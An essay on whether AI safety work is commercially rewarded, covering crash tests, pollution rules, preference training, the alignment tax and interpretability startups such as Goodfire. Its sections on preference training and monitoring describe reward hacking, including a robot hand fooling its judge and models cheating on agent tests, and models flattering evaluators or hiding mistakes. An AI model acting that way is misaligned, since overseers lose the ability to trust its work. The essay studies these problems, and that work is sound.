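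Public test scores leave carmakers free to build unsafe cars but make the lack of safety harder to hide. The US government began publishing crash-test results for new cars in the late 1970s and later turned them into star ratings. Scores let firms profit from safety improvements that buyers could not otherwise see, but only those that the test measures. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, began testing crashes in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Carmakers strengthened that side. When the institute ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, only one did equally well. AI developers could likewise respond to public scores by improving their models mainly on what the tests measure.

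### Pollution rules and the Porter hypothesis

Lower pollution is harder to use as a selling point, since a cleaner factory mostly benefits people who don't buy from it. Michael Porter, a business economist at Harvard, nevertheless argued in the 1990s that well-designed environmental rules could make firms more competitive. Economists now distinguish several versions of this claim, known as the Porter hypothesis.

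- The weak version holds that regulation prompts firms to innovate.
- The strong version holds that the innovation more than repays what the regulation costs them.
- The narrow version holds that flexible rules, such as a tax on emissions, prompt more innovation than rules that prescribe a particular technology.

Skeptics ask why a firm would need a rule to make it do something profitable, and spillovers offer one answer. Dechezleprêtre, Martin and Mohnen (2013), in *Knowledge spillovers from clean and dirty technologies*, describe a model in which a cleaner process is also more productive, but each firm waits for another to try it first and make the mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the process would save each of five firms $7 million. The first to adopt it would spend $10 million, and the others, having watched, would spend $4 million each. Together they would gain $9 million,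 but the first would lose $3 million, so no firm adopts the process until a rule sets a deadline. The strong version can therefore be true of the industry even though the firm that did the pioneering work still loses money.

Reviews fairly consistently support the weak version of the Porter hypothesis, that regulation spurs innovation. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, a meta-analysis of 58 papers, found that environmental regulation generally increased green innovation and that flexible rules could foster it. Support is much less secure for the strong version, that this innovation raises profits. Cohen and Tubb (2018) saw little consensus on how far it does, and gathered 103 publications on the question in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*. The weak version has also been tested more often. It was the most common version in the 84 highly cited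 studies that Lah and Kotnik (2025) examined in *Empirical Evaluation of the Porter Hypothesis*.

Whether the strong version holds seems to depend on the setting. *Market-based environmental regulation and competitiveness* (Mansouri and Tounsi, 2026) found that environmental taxes raised productivity and research spending in developed economies but had little effect in developing ones. Firms in richer countries may have more engineers and easier access to credit, so a tax can push them into research instead of just adding to their costs.

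Even if a rule leads a firm to do a great deal of research, that alone would not relieve competitive pressure, because the research can cost more than it earns. The rule helps the firm if its rivals must obey it too, as with seat belts, or if the research is profitable.

### Comparing clean and dirty patents

If clean technology produces larger spillovers than the dirty technology it replaces, a shift toward it could benefit the economy even before counting the cleaner air. Dechezleprêtre and his co-authors tested whether it does, using more than a million inventions from 1950 to 2005 and about three million citations to them. A patent must cite the earlier patents it builds on, so a frequently cited invention has probably helped more people invent something else.

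Clean inventions received an average of 3.36 citations and dirty ones 2.29, but several other differences between the two groups affect these averages. Clean patents are newer, for example, so they have had less time to collect citations but come from a period when inventors cited more. The study therefore compared clean and dirty patents from the same sector, patent office and year. It adjusted for the number of earlier patents in the field and for signs of quality, such as how many countries the inventor had filed in. It also excluded inventors' citations of their own work, which aren't spillovers.

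| Sector | Clean technology | Dirty technology | Extra citations reported | Exact conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Biofuel | Gasoline from oil | 23% | 26% |
| Cars | Electric cars | Combustion engines | 35% | 42% |
| Energy | Renewables | Fossil fuels | 49% | 62% |
| Lighting | LEDs | Incandescent bulbs | 160% | 393% |
| All four | | | 43% | 53% |

The last column is needed because the statistical model uses logarithms. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues read its coefficients directly as percentages, which is accurate enough for small differences but not for large ones. The lighting coefficient of 1.596 means that LED patents received almost five times (e^1.596) as many citations as similar patents on incandescent bulbs.

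Patents that cite clean inventions are also cited more than patents that cite dirty ones. The citation advantage for clean technology remained when the researchers excluded citations added by patent examiners. This check is important because examiners add a large share of all citations, often to patents the inventors don't know. In a 2017 revision, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also looked at inventors who had worked on both kinds of technology and found that their clean patents still received more citations than their dirty ones.

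The researchers also separated "grey" inventions, which make a dirty technology less dirty, such as a more efficient gasoline engine. In cars and energy, clean patents received the most citations, grey ones fewer and purely dirty ones the fewest. An incremental safety fix to an existing AI model looks more like a grey invention than a clean one. If the analogy holds, new approaches to building safe systems would have larger spillovers than such fixes.

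But cleanliness may not be the cause of these larger spillovers. Clean patents had spillovers similar to those in other young fields, such as information technology, and in the 2017 comparison robotics and nanotechnology had even larger ones. An early discovery in any new field gives later inventors more to build on. The economy probably gains useful knowledge if policy moves engineers from coal to solar power, but it may not if they come from robotics. The study also classified patents by what the invention does, regardless of why anyone paid for it, and many people worked on LEDs to make a better light.

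Citations also don't show that clean research is profitable for the firm that does it. They count use by other people, so they are evidence of a large B, the total commercial benefit, but provide little evidence about s, the share the firm keeps. The 2017 revision found that a firm's stock market value rose more when its inventions built on clean knowledge than on dirty knowledge, but this measures the benefit to the firm using the knowledge rather than the firm that produced it.

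### Where safety and profit came apart

In these industries, safety was profitable when the faults that endangered people also shut down equipment, or when buyers could see the protection they were buying. Rules often made it profitable by keeping unsafe plants idle or by requiring every firm to offer some kind of protection. This pattern is useful, but two cases show how far it can fail.

After the Three Mile Island accident, safer nuclear plants were also more reliable, and a strict regulator punished unsafe operation, so owners should have profited from safety. Yet Rust and Rothwell estimated that the changes after the accident eliminated more than 90% of the expected profit from continuing to run existing reactors. They assumed that owners maximized profit, and inferred how costly owners considered each choice from when plants ran, refueled or shut down, rather than from company accounts.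 The estimate depends on a simplified model that treats all plants alike. It also includes the effect of state regulators who stopped letting utilities charge customers for all their costs.

The two results are compatible because a rule can make each further repair worthwhile while making the whole business less profitable. After 1979 an owner who fixed a fault might avoid weeks of shutdown at $1 million a day, but also had to pay for inspections, training and new equipment that earned nothing. Other nuclear plants faced the same costs, but coal plants did not. In 1990 the median nuclear plant produced power for 4.69 cents per kilowatt-hour, including construction costs, and the median coal plant for 2.76 cents. Utilities canceled more than 100 reactors and ordered no new ones between the accident and 1995. Nuclear News notes that the Kewaunee and Vermont Yankee reactors closed in 2013 and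 2014 despite performing strongly. A rule eases competitive pressure only among the firms it covers, which matters for AI if some developers are not covered.

Air bags sold well but may not have made their buyers safer. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, studied individual drivers and found that safety-conscious ones were more likely to get air bags and antilock brakes, but that the devices had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. The researchers inferred that drivers used the extra protection to make faster trips.

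That can't be true of all car safety. US road deaths per mile fell by more than two-thirds between the late 1960s and 1994, and researchers credit seat belts and air bags with part of the drop. An insignificant result may also mean that the sample was too small to detect a modest benefit. But crash tests can't measure the risk described in the study, that people may drive faster when their cars have air bags. Businesses that buy a more dependable AI agent might likewise check its work less often or give it more dangerous jobs, though the developer would still have made the sale.

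## Training models on human preferences

The strongest evidence that AI safety research can make money comes from preference training, which teaches a model to produce the outputs people prefer. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind made it practical in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT in 2022. But it is hard to say how much of ChatGPT's commercial success is due to preference training, or whether the money helped safety.

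### How the method works

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by giving it a score, called a reward, and adjusting the system to earn a higher one. In a video game, the reward can be the points. But nobody knows how to write a formula that scores a robot on how well it cleans a table, and a slightly wrong formula may teach the robot to do something its owner doesn't want. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, linked this difficulty to fears that AI systems would pursue goals that differ from ours. Their three-step method relies on human judgment, because people can often recognize good behavior even when they can't define or demonstrate it.

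1. Collect comparisons. A person looks at two outputs and picks the better one. In 2017 the outputs were video clips one or two seconds long. For a chatbot, they are different answers to the same request.

2. Fit a reward model. A second neural network learns to score outputs so that the ones people prefer get higher scores.

3. Optimize the original system against the reward model. Reinforcement learning adjusts the system to produce outputs that get high scores. The developers can then collect comparisons of its new outputs and repeat the process.

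The second step uses a formula much like the one behind chess ratings. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit people's choices as closely as possible.

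The reward model makes the method practical because it can score outputs that no person has seen. In the 2017 experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the systems did. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing their own formula to reward backflips, and that formula produced a less elegant backflip.

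### From backflips to ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced the method as "one step towards building safe AI systems". Christiano later wrote that he wanted to get a basic technique working so that researchers could study how it failed, for example when people can't tell whether an AI system has done a job well. He recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments. This somewhat supports Elicit's view that companies overlook good safety methods. But Christiano and colleagues expected that removing the need for a hand-written reward would greatly expand the uses of reinforcement learning, so they knew the method could be valuable for reasons other than safety.

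OpenAI's language model GPT-3 needed such a method because it had learned to predict the next word on web pages, not to do what a user asks. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a time-traveling frog, it produced three more writing assignments instead of a story.

To fix this, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to some requests and rank models' answers to other requests (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). They created InstructGPT by first training GPT-3 to imitate the contractors' answers, then applying preference training. Raters preferred the answers of the smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A smaller model is cheaper to train, as Fortune (2022) pointed out, and also cheaper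 to run.

The researchers also compared the full-size InstructGPT with several versions of GPT-3.

| Version of GPT-3 | How often raters preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| Original | 85% |
| Original, with examples in the prompt | 71% |
| Trained on FLAN, a collection of academic language tasks | 78% |
| Trained on T0, a similar collection | 79% |
| Trained only to imitate the contractors' answers | 73% |

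GPT-3 is now several generations out of date, so these figures are history. They still matter to the dispute about what preference training contributed.

The safety gains were mixed. On tasks where the model was supposed to use only the text it had been given, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when a user asked it to be respectful, but did no better without that request and did worse when a user asked for something toxic. It was no less biased than GPT-3, and it followed most harmful instructions because the researchers had not yet trained it to refuse. Customers therefore mostly got a more obedient model, which Ouyang and colleagues warned is easier to misuse.

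In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that InstructGPT had become the default for customers who built software on OpenAI's models, and called this the first use of the company's alignment research in a product. ChatGPT followed in November. OpenAI trained it by the same methods, adding conversations in which contractors wrote both sides (OpenAI, 2022). Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster.

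### Would ChatGPT have succeeded without it?

The New York Times' *The Secret Ingredient of ChatGPT Is Human Advice* compared ChatGPT with Galactica, a chatbot that Meta had released two weeks earlier and then withdrawn after complaints that it made up historical events. Both used the same basic technology, but only OpenAI had refined its chatbot with human feedback. That feedback may help explain why ChatGPT fared better, though the two products also differed in other ways.

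The last row of the InstructGPT table bears on Christiano's dispute with Habryka over whether imitating good conversations would have worked about as well as preference training. By the chess-rating formula, InstructGPT's 73% win rate against the imitation-trained model corresponds to a lead of about 1 point, and its 85% win rate against GPT-3 to about 1.7. By this rough estimate, imitation supplied about 0.7 points of InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3 and preference training about 1 point, a little over half. Preference training's contribution was not negligible, but these comparisons reflect raters' preferences and don't measure how much customers would have paid for the improvement.

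Readers of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* looked for evidence in two later OpenAI models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that human reviewers had rated highest, and trained text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano thought the difference was real but modest. One reader had found the older model's dialogue unimpressive and ChatGPT much better on the day it came out. But the older model had also learned from people's ratings, so the comparison tests only the reinforcement learning step. The two models may also have had different training data.

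Habryka thought Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, was a better test. He called it "economically unviable" because it behaved so badly in early 2023, and he had read a guess that Microsoft had trained it without reinforcement learning. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it poorly, since older models trained without reinforcement learning repeated themselves less than Sydney did. Habryka's argument is weak evidence because it relies on a guess about Microsoft's methods.

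It is also hard to say when someone else would have developed preference training. Researchers had been training simple systems on human feedback since at least 2009. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm took the same basic approach as one from 2012, and that their main contribution was making it work with modern neural networks on much harder tasks. By 2019 other researchers had used human feedback to improve translation and dialogue systems. Christiano expected that John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, would have done the same thing or something equally good without the safety team's work. Habryka found this unconvincing because Schulman cared about safety too.

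A delay of months or a few years seems more likely than a decade. The main ideas were already public, and any company trying to sell a language model that answered requests with more requests had an obvious reason to fix that behavior.

One critic argued that Christiano's work on preference training either did no good, because other people would have developed it anyway, or sped up dangerous capabilities, because they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner can matter a great deal even if it would have happened eventually. This is a fair defense of the work, but by the same reasoning, the harm from starting a race sooner also matters.

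Christiano and Habryka disagreed less than Habryka's figure of $10 billion in extra investment suggested. Habryka was counting all AI investment, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. Christiano said he would probably accept an increase of 2% to 5% on that definition. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed very powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the new money would go more directly into building such systems and partly because he feared a race between Google and Microsoft. Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, so the share due to preference training would be smaller.

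### What safety training costs

InstructGPT followed instructions better than GPT-3 but did worse on several standard tests. Its scores fell on the reading comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP, on HellaSwag, which involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, and on French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this decline an alignment tax and reduced it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the preference training. InstructGPT then scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still lower on the other three.

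They considered this a low tax. Later research found similar losses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Lin and colleagues in which preference training made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy they tried was model merging, which combines the parameters of different versions of a model. However, the survey concluded that even the better remedies leave a slight loss.

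Researchers have measured much larger losses when they train reasoning models to refuse dangerous requests. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that training models to reason made them less safe. Refusal training restored much of the safety but cut reasoning accuracy by 15.16 points in a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters and by 14.64 points in LIMO, another model. Training on SafeChain, a different set of safety examples, reduced reasoning accuracy less but also restored less safety.

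A loss of 15 points could matter a great deal to a business. A hypothetical model that solved 60 of every 100 problems before the training would solve only 45 afterward. That is 25% fewer, well above the 10% that Leike thought might be prohibitive.

Some of this loss comes from the choice of training data. Researchers often take safety examples from a different model or from people, and *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested whether the difference between those examples and the target model's own outputs causes the loss. Rewriting the examples to resemble the model's outputs improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% on one dataset and 21.2% on another, compared with ordinary training on the original examples, and the models stayed about as safe. Reasoning got worse as the examples moved further from the model's usual outputs.

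In November 2026, *SAVeR²* (2026) gave the tax a formal definition. Let J₀ be a model's reasoning performance before safety training and J₁ its performance afterward. The tax is

J₀ − J₁

if performance falls, and zero if it doesn't. The same work proposes a training method meant to avoid the tax. It first teaches the model to reason about safety, then picks training examples of moderate difficulty, and finally uses reinforcement learning with rewards that a computer can check. The definition covers only lost performance, not the time and money that a three-stage process costs the developer.

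These results support the critic of AE Studio who expected the gains from training for helpfulness to hide a loss in performance from training models to refuse requests. Better methods can reduce that loss, perhaps to nothing, which would remove one reason for a company to skip refusal training but would not by itself make the training profitable. However, the measurements come from published training methods on a few models, and the largest AI companies may have found ways to reduce the loss further.

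### Learning to please the grader

The reward model predicts imperfectly what people want, and people can misjudge what is good for them. A system can earn a high score by exploiting either kind of error.

In 2017, OpenAI was training a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, but the hand learned to move between the object and the camera so that it appeared to the human judge to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to see. The same year, in the video game Pong, a system trained against a reward model that no longer received new human comparisons sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it repeated the same volley endlessly.

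Language models developed milder versions of the problem. OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT was often too wordy, partly because its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a question had a clear answer, and the researchers suspected this was because they had told contractors to reward humility. Their reward models correctly predicted which answer a new contractor would prefer only about 70% of the time. Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so much of the error reflects real disagreement, but the reward model's score is still an imprecise target for training.

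The more serious worry is that a model will learn to flatter or deceive the people who judge it. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) warned that models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear instead of the truth, especially on work that people find hard to check. Schulman was more reassuring in Patel's interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, where he said preference training felt very safe because the model is only trying to write something that pleases a person and has no concern about anything else in the world. But training a model to please people rewards flattery whenever it works, and rewards hiding mistakes that the person checking the work would not notice.

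This weakens the case that preference training is a safety method with commercial benefits. Customers have many of the same blind spots as raters, and a flattering answer may please both. High sales are therefore good evidence that a model is agreeable, but weaker evidence of honesty.

### Who gained, and what it did for safety

Preference training clearly completed the first of the four steps by which safety research could ease competition, because it produced something people would pay for. OpenAI's customers on average preferred InstructGPT to the older models, though OpenAI reported that some found it much less creative.

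OpenAI earned a return on the method but could not keep it to itself. DeepMind (2017) credited the original research to three of its own employees and three at OpenAI, so two rivals had the method from the start. OpenAI then published how it trained InstructGPT and said it wanted every developer of very powerful AI to use the best alignment techniques. A large company could copy the method cheaply. The training used less than 2% of the computing power that had gone into GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback, which would cost $500,000 at a hypothetical wage of $25 an hour. Researchers soon found simpler versions. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes three, including a 2023 method called direct preference optimization, which learns from people's comparisons without a separate reward model. ChatGPT's name and users were probably a more durable advantage for OpenAI, because rivals couldn't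 get them from published research.

It is less clear whether the return led to more safety work. OpenAI hoped that InstructGPT would inspire other companies to invest more in alignment, and those companies later spent heavily on human feedback. But Ouyang and colleagues noted that companies commonly train models on human data just to make them work well in a particular product. Feedback bought for that reason isn't additional safety work. In August 2022, seven months after InstructGPT became the default, OpenAI wrote that it was underinvesting in robustness and interpretability. That was before ChatGPT came out, so it doesn't show what OpenAI did with the larger returns that followed.

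Christiano's best argument on this point is that researchers had to get simple preference training working before they could make progress on harder problems. Some later research did build on it. For example, OpenAI trained a model to criticize its own summaries, and people who read the criticisms found 50% more flaws. Research like this could help when a task is too hard for people to judge alone. That is a real benefit to safety, but it doesn't show how much of the research would have happened without a profitable product.

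There is little sign that preference training reduced the pressure to compromise safety. It helped OpenAI launch a product that its competitors rushed to match, and once they had the method too, it gave none of them much of a lead that they could use to proceed more cautiously. Schulman told Patel that if AI as capable as people arrived within a few years, the companies would probably need to agree on limits to training or release, because otherwise they might have to compromise safety to stay ahead.

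## Commercial returns to interpretability

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an output, has a smaller market than preference training. People will pay for a model that answers their questions, but most don't care how it arrives at a good answer. The most likely buyers are developers who need to know why a model misbehaves and organizations that can't use a model until they understand it. Investors have put at least $200 million into one startup that sells to both groups. The interpretability method with the best-documented practical result is one of the simplest.

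### How the methods work

A language model turns each word or part of a word it reads into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list at each of its layers. Engineers don't choose what the numbers mean. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared making a model to growing a plant, because developers set the conditions but can't predict the exact structure that results.

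A probe is a small formula that reads one property from the activations. Researchers collect examples with and without the property, such as harmful and harmless requests, and find the weights that best separate the two groups. If x is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant, a linear probe calculates

w · x + b,

which means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding everything up. A total above zero counts as harmful. In the simplest version, w is the average activations for the harmful examples minus the average for the harmless ones.

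Probes require almost no extra computation. A model with 9 billion parameters does about 9 billion multiplications for each word, and a probe on 4,000 activations adds about 4,000 more. Running a second model of the same size on the same text would double the computation.

However, a probe finds only what researchers already know to look for. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to list a model's concepts without labeled examples. This is difficult because a model has more concepts than activations and stores them on top of one another, so a single activation rarely stands for a single concept. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns a large set of directions, d₁, d₂ and so on, and rewrites the activations as

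x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training penalizes a sparse autoencoder for using many directions at once, so nearly all of their coefficients are zero for any given word. Researchers call each direction a feature and work out its meaning from the texts that activate it, often with another AI model's help. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its older models. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

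Steering changes a model's behavior by adding a multiple of a feature to the model's activations or subtracting it. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations. A business might want to turn down a feature that represents making things up.

### Autoencoders against simple probes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders but had no list of a model's true concepts to check them against. The team reasoned that if autoencoders would eventually help catch a deceptive model, they should already make some practical task easier. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose the task of detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards).

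The researchers trained probes on activations from Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters, using 4,046 examples. They tested the probes on 3,850 examples from other datasets, some with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The researchers expected autoencoder features to do well on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that uses only a few concepts has fewer chances to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

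| What the probe reads | Training prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All the activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One autoencoder feature | Poor | Much worse than using all the activations |
| About 20 features | Good | Clearly worse than using all the activations |

Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on activations rebuilt from an autoencoder's features, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost information about harm.

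The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. The researchers had used the autoencoders' features to discover that harmful and harmless prompts were formatted differently, such as in whether they ended in brackets, and had removed those differences before the test. Otherwise, the linear probes might have learned to detect brackets. Smith and colleagues said that one task would not have changed their minds, but other teams had been getting similar results. Smith's team stopped prioritizing basic research on autoencoders and suggested that the field had invested too much in them.

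Other studies, some done at about the same time, have mostly supported these findings. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that autoencoders at first seemed promising for tasks such as spotting poor-quality data, but that simple methods could achieve similar results. Two of its five authors had also worked on the DeepMind study, so the two results aren't fully independent. The researchers also warned, in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, that an autoencoder that rebuilds activations more accurately may be no better at practical tasks. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026), a separate group built artificial data whose true features they knew, and autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

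Others in the field are more optimistic. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) wrote that he and his colleagues were used to skepticism or outright dismissal, but that technical innovation had been incredibly fast and success stories were multiplying.

The DeepMind result is encouraging for anyone who wants a monitor that is inexpensive to run, and Smith and colleagues expected linear probes to have many practical uses of that kind. The result is weaker evidence for a spillover from ambitious interpretability research, because linear probes were already a common baseline and a company could have adopted them without paying anyone to catalog millions of features.

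### What customers could pay for

The evidence for commercial returns is strongest for monitoring. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the startup Goodfire, examines reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating instead of doing the task. Three leading open models did this in 50% to 96% of attempts on three tests of AI agents. The count includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying a memorized solution, which are much milder than breaking into a computer. Goodfire's probes, which started from a pattern found in simple made-up code examples, caught cases that a language model missed when it read the agents' written reasoning.

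A monitor that reads text also becomes expensive at the scale of AI companies. Goodfire notes that one Anthropic investigation of security incidents covered 481 million transcripts. At a hypothetical one cent per transcript, having a language model read them all would cost $4.8 million. A company could instead run a probe on every transcript and have the language model read only those the probe flags. If it flagged 2%, the reading would cost $96,000.

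Debugging is the next most promising use. In September 2026, Ai2, a nonprofit that releases its models and their training data, described how Goodfire had used its materials to trace unwanted behavior to individual examples in preference training. Goodfire then tested fixes that kept the broader gains from the training. A developer might pay well for this if it avoids retraining a large model. But Kantamneni and colleagues' results suggest that a simpler search of the data might have found the same examples. Amodei describes an experiment in which one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams looked for it. Several found it, some with the help of interpretability tools, which shows that the tools can help but not that they were necessary.

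Companies also want models that make fewer false statements. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* reports that the company halved one language model's hallucinations by using interpretability to guide training. It doesn't report how much ordinary training for accuracy would have achieved. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* reports that one of the company's methods costs about a ninetieth as much per intervention as using a language model as the judge, with no loss on standard benchmarks. If that result holds for other customers, the saving could attract buyers with no interest in safety.

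A probe could also flag private data before a model passes it on. Ordinary software already finds card and phone numbers cheaply by their format, so a probe would be worth paying for only if it caught harder cases, such as a description that identifies a patient without naming them.

Regulation could create another market for interpretability. Amodei pointed out that the law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions, which prevents them from using models that nobody can explain. But lenders can already use a simple scoring formula that shows why an application was refused. Interpretability would have to make a complex model explainable enough to satisfy the law, and that model would have to predict defaults well enough to justify the extra expense. A list of active features might not meet the legal standard, since it doesn't necessarily show which of them caused the refusal.

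The US military's research agency, DARPA, tried to meet a similar need with its Explainable AI program, which ran from 2017 to 2021. The program funded university and company teams to build systems that could explain their outputs to users, for example by highlighting the parts of a picture that most influenced an answer. It produced published methods and a free software toolkit, which companies can use without paying the researchers. Any commercial benefit is therefore hard to trace, and most of it goes to someone other than the researchers, which makes the program a better example of a social return than a private one.

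Scientific discovery is the use furthest from safety. Some AI models predict biological data better than human experts, and may have learned patterns that scientists haven't found. Goodfire examined a model built by the company Prima Mente and trained on chemical marks on DNA, and reported a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. It called this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering such a model. Goodfire also reported that a materials-design model produced about 30% more viable candidates after receiving feedback from its own activations. These results are early. A biomarker still has to work in new patients before anyone can sell a test, and a candidate material may be too expensive to manufacture.

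### Goodfire as a test of the business

Goodfire has tried to build a whole company on this research. *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* reports that Goodfire raised $50 million less than a year after its founding, with Anthropic among the investors. It later raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. These sums reflect what investors expect the company to earn. In announcing the second round, Goodfire named Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organization, as partners but gave no revenue figures.

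The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* reports that businesses pay $1,000 a month per user for Silico, Goodfire's software for studying and changing models, and that custom research projects can easily reach seven figures. If investors wanted $1 of yearly revenue for every $20 of Goodfire's $1.25 billion valuation, the company would need $62.5 million a year, or about 5,200 Silico users. About 63 projects at $1 million each would bring in the same amount, but each project takes time from research engineers, who are scarce.

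The greatest interest came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches, including the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times during this period. OpenAI considered buying the startup for at least four times its earlier valuation. The timing fits the argument that alarming incidents make safety work commercially attractive. A forecast of Goodfire's sales based on 2026 could also be too high if the alarm fades.

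OpenAI recently considered buying Goodfire, which turned it down because it thought it could be more valuable if it wasn't acquired, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would examine its models from inside the company. Goodfire will monitor and debug training runs and help with alignment, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. The arrangement is good evidence that a leading AI company finds interpretability useful, but OpenAI's recent interest in buying Goodfire makes Goodfire an awkward choice as an independent judge of the company.

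Goodfire's commercial success may also pay for a small amount of safety research that wouldn't otherwise happen. The company plans to offer discounts and grants to safety researchers who want to use Silico.

### A commercial advantage, or a gift to the race

Amodei made the most direct claim that interpretability could help a company compete. He wrote that Anthropic would try to use it commercially "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that place a high value on explanations. He said competitors who didn't want this to happen should invest more in interpretability too.

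The two parts of this appeal conflict, because if competitors follow Amodei's advice, interpretability improves faster but Anthropic's advantage shrinks. Exclusivity is harder still because Anthropic has invested in a startup that now works for OpenAI. Amodei named no product or customer for which interpretability had been decisive. Anthropic's rapid revenue growth since then doesn't show that interpretability attracted customers, who may simply have wanted its models' abilities.

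Although he was enthusiastic about the commercial value of interpretability, he looked to governments, not commercial returns, to ease the competitive pressure on cautious companies. He hoped that interpretability could reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, but feared that AI would advance too quickly. His main proposal for gaining time was to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, which he thought could give democratic countries a lead of one or two years and let them use part of it for interpretability. If the United States and China reached powerful AI at the same time, he expected any slowdown to be essentially impossible.

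*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* takes a much darker view of the same commercial value. Its author was surprised by how much the United States spent on the space race until a friend pointed out that landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. Scientists could believe they were working on a great scientific project while also improving nuclear missiles. Similarly, interpretability researchers may believe they are making AI safe while helping AI companies find inefficiencies in their models and build more powerful ones. The author thinks commercial incentives help explain why interpretability has become such a large part of alignment research.

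The essay's main example is Hyena, a design meant to replace attention, the part of most language models that relates each word to the others. The computation ordinary attention requires grows with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times as long requires a hundred times as much. Hyena's designers wrote that tests from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer models in detail, had helped to guide simpler designs that need less computation. This shows that the knowledge can spread to capability research, but not how much faster AI has advanced as a result.

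A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* supported the historical side of the analogy, arguing that NASA's satellite work probably had military uses too. But the commenter added that spacesuits, life support and the rest of human spaceflight turned out to be almost useless to the military, though nobody could have been sure of that at the time. Some of the Apollo program's spending therefore did little to help in the arms race.

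Some commenters on the essay suggested more ordinary reasons for interpretability's popularity. They said it prepares people for regular jobs in machine learning, and that AI companies find it easy to judge because it draws on skills they already have. Neither explanation depends on interpretability improving products. The author later acknowledged that the essay had omitted these explanations, but still mostly stood behind its main claim, that interpretability won't be enough to save the world and could considerably boost capabilities.

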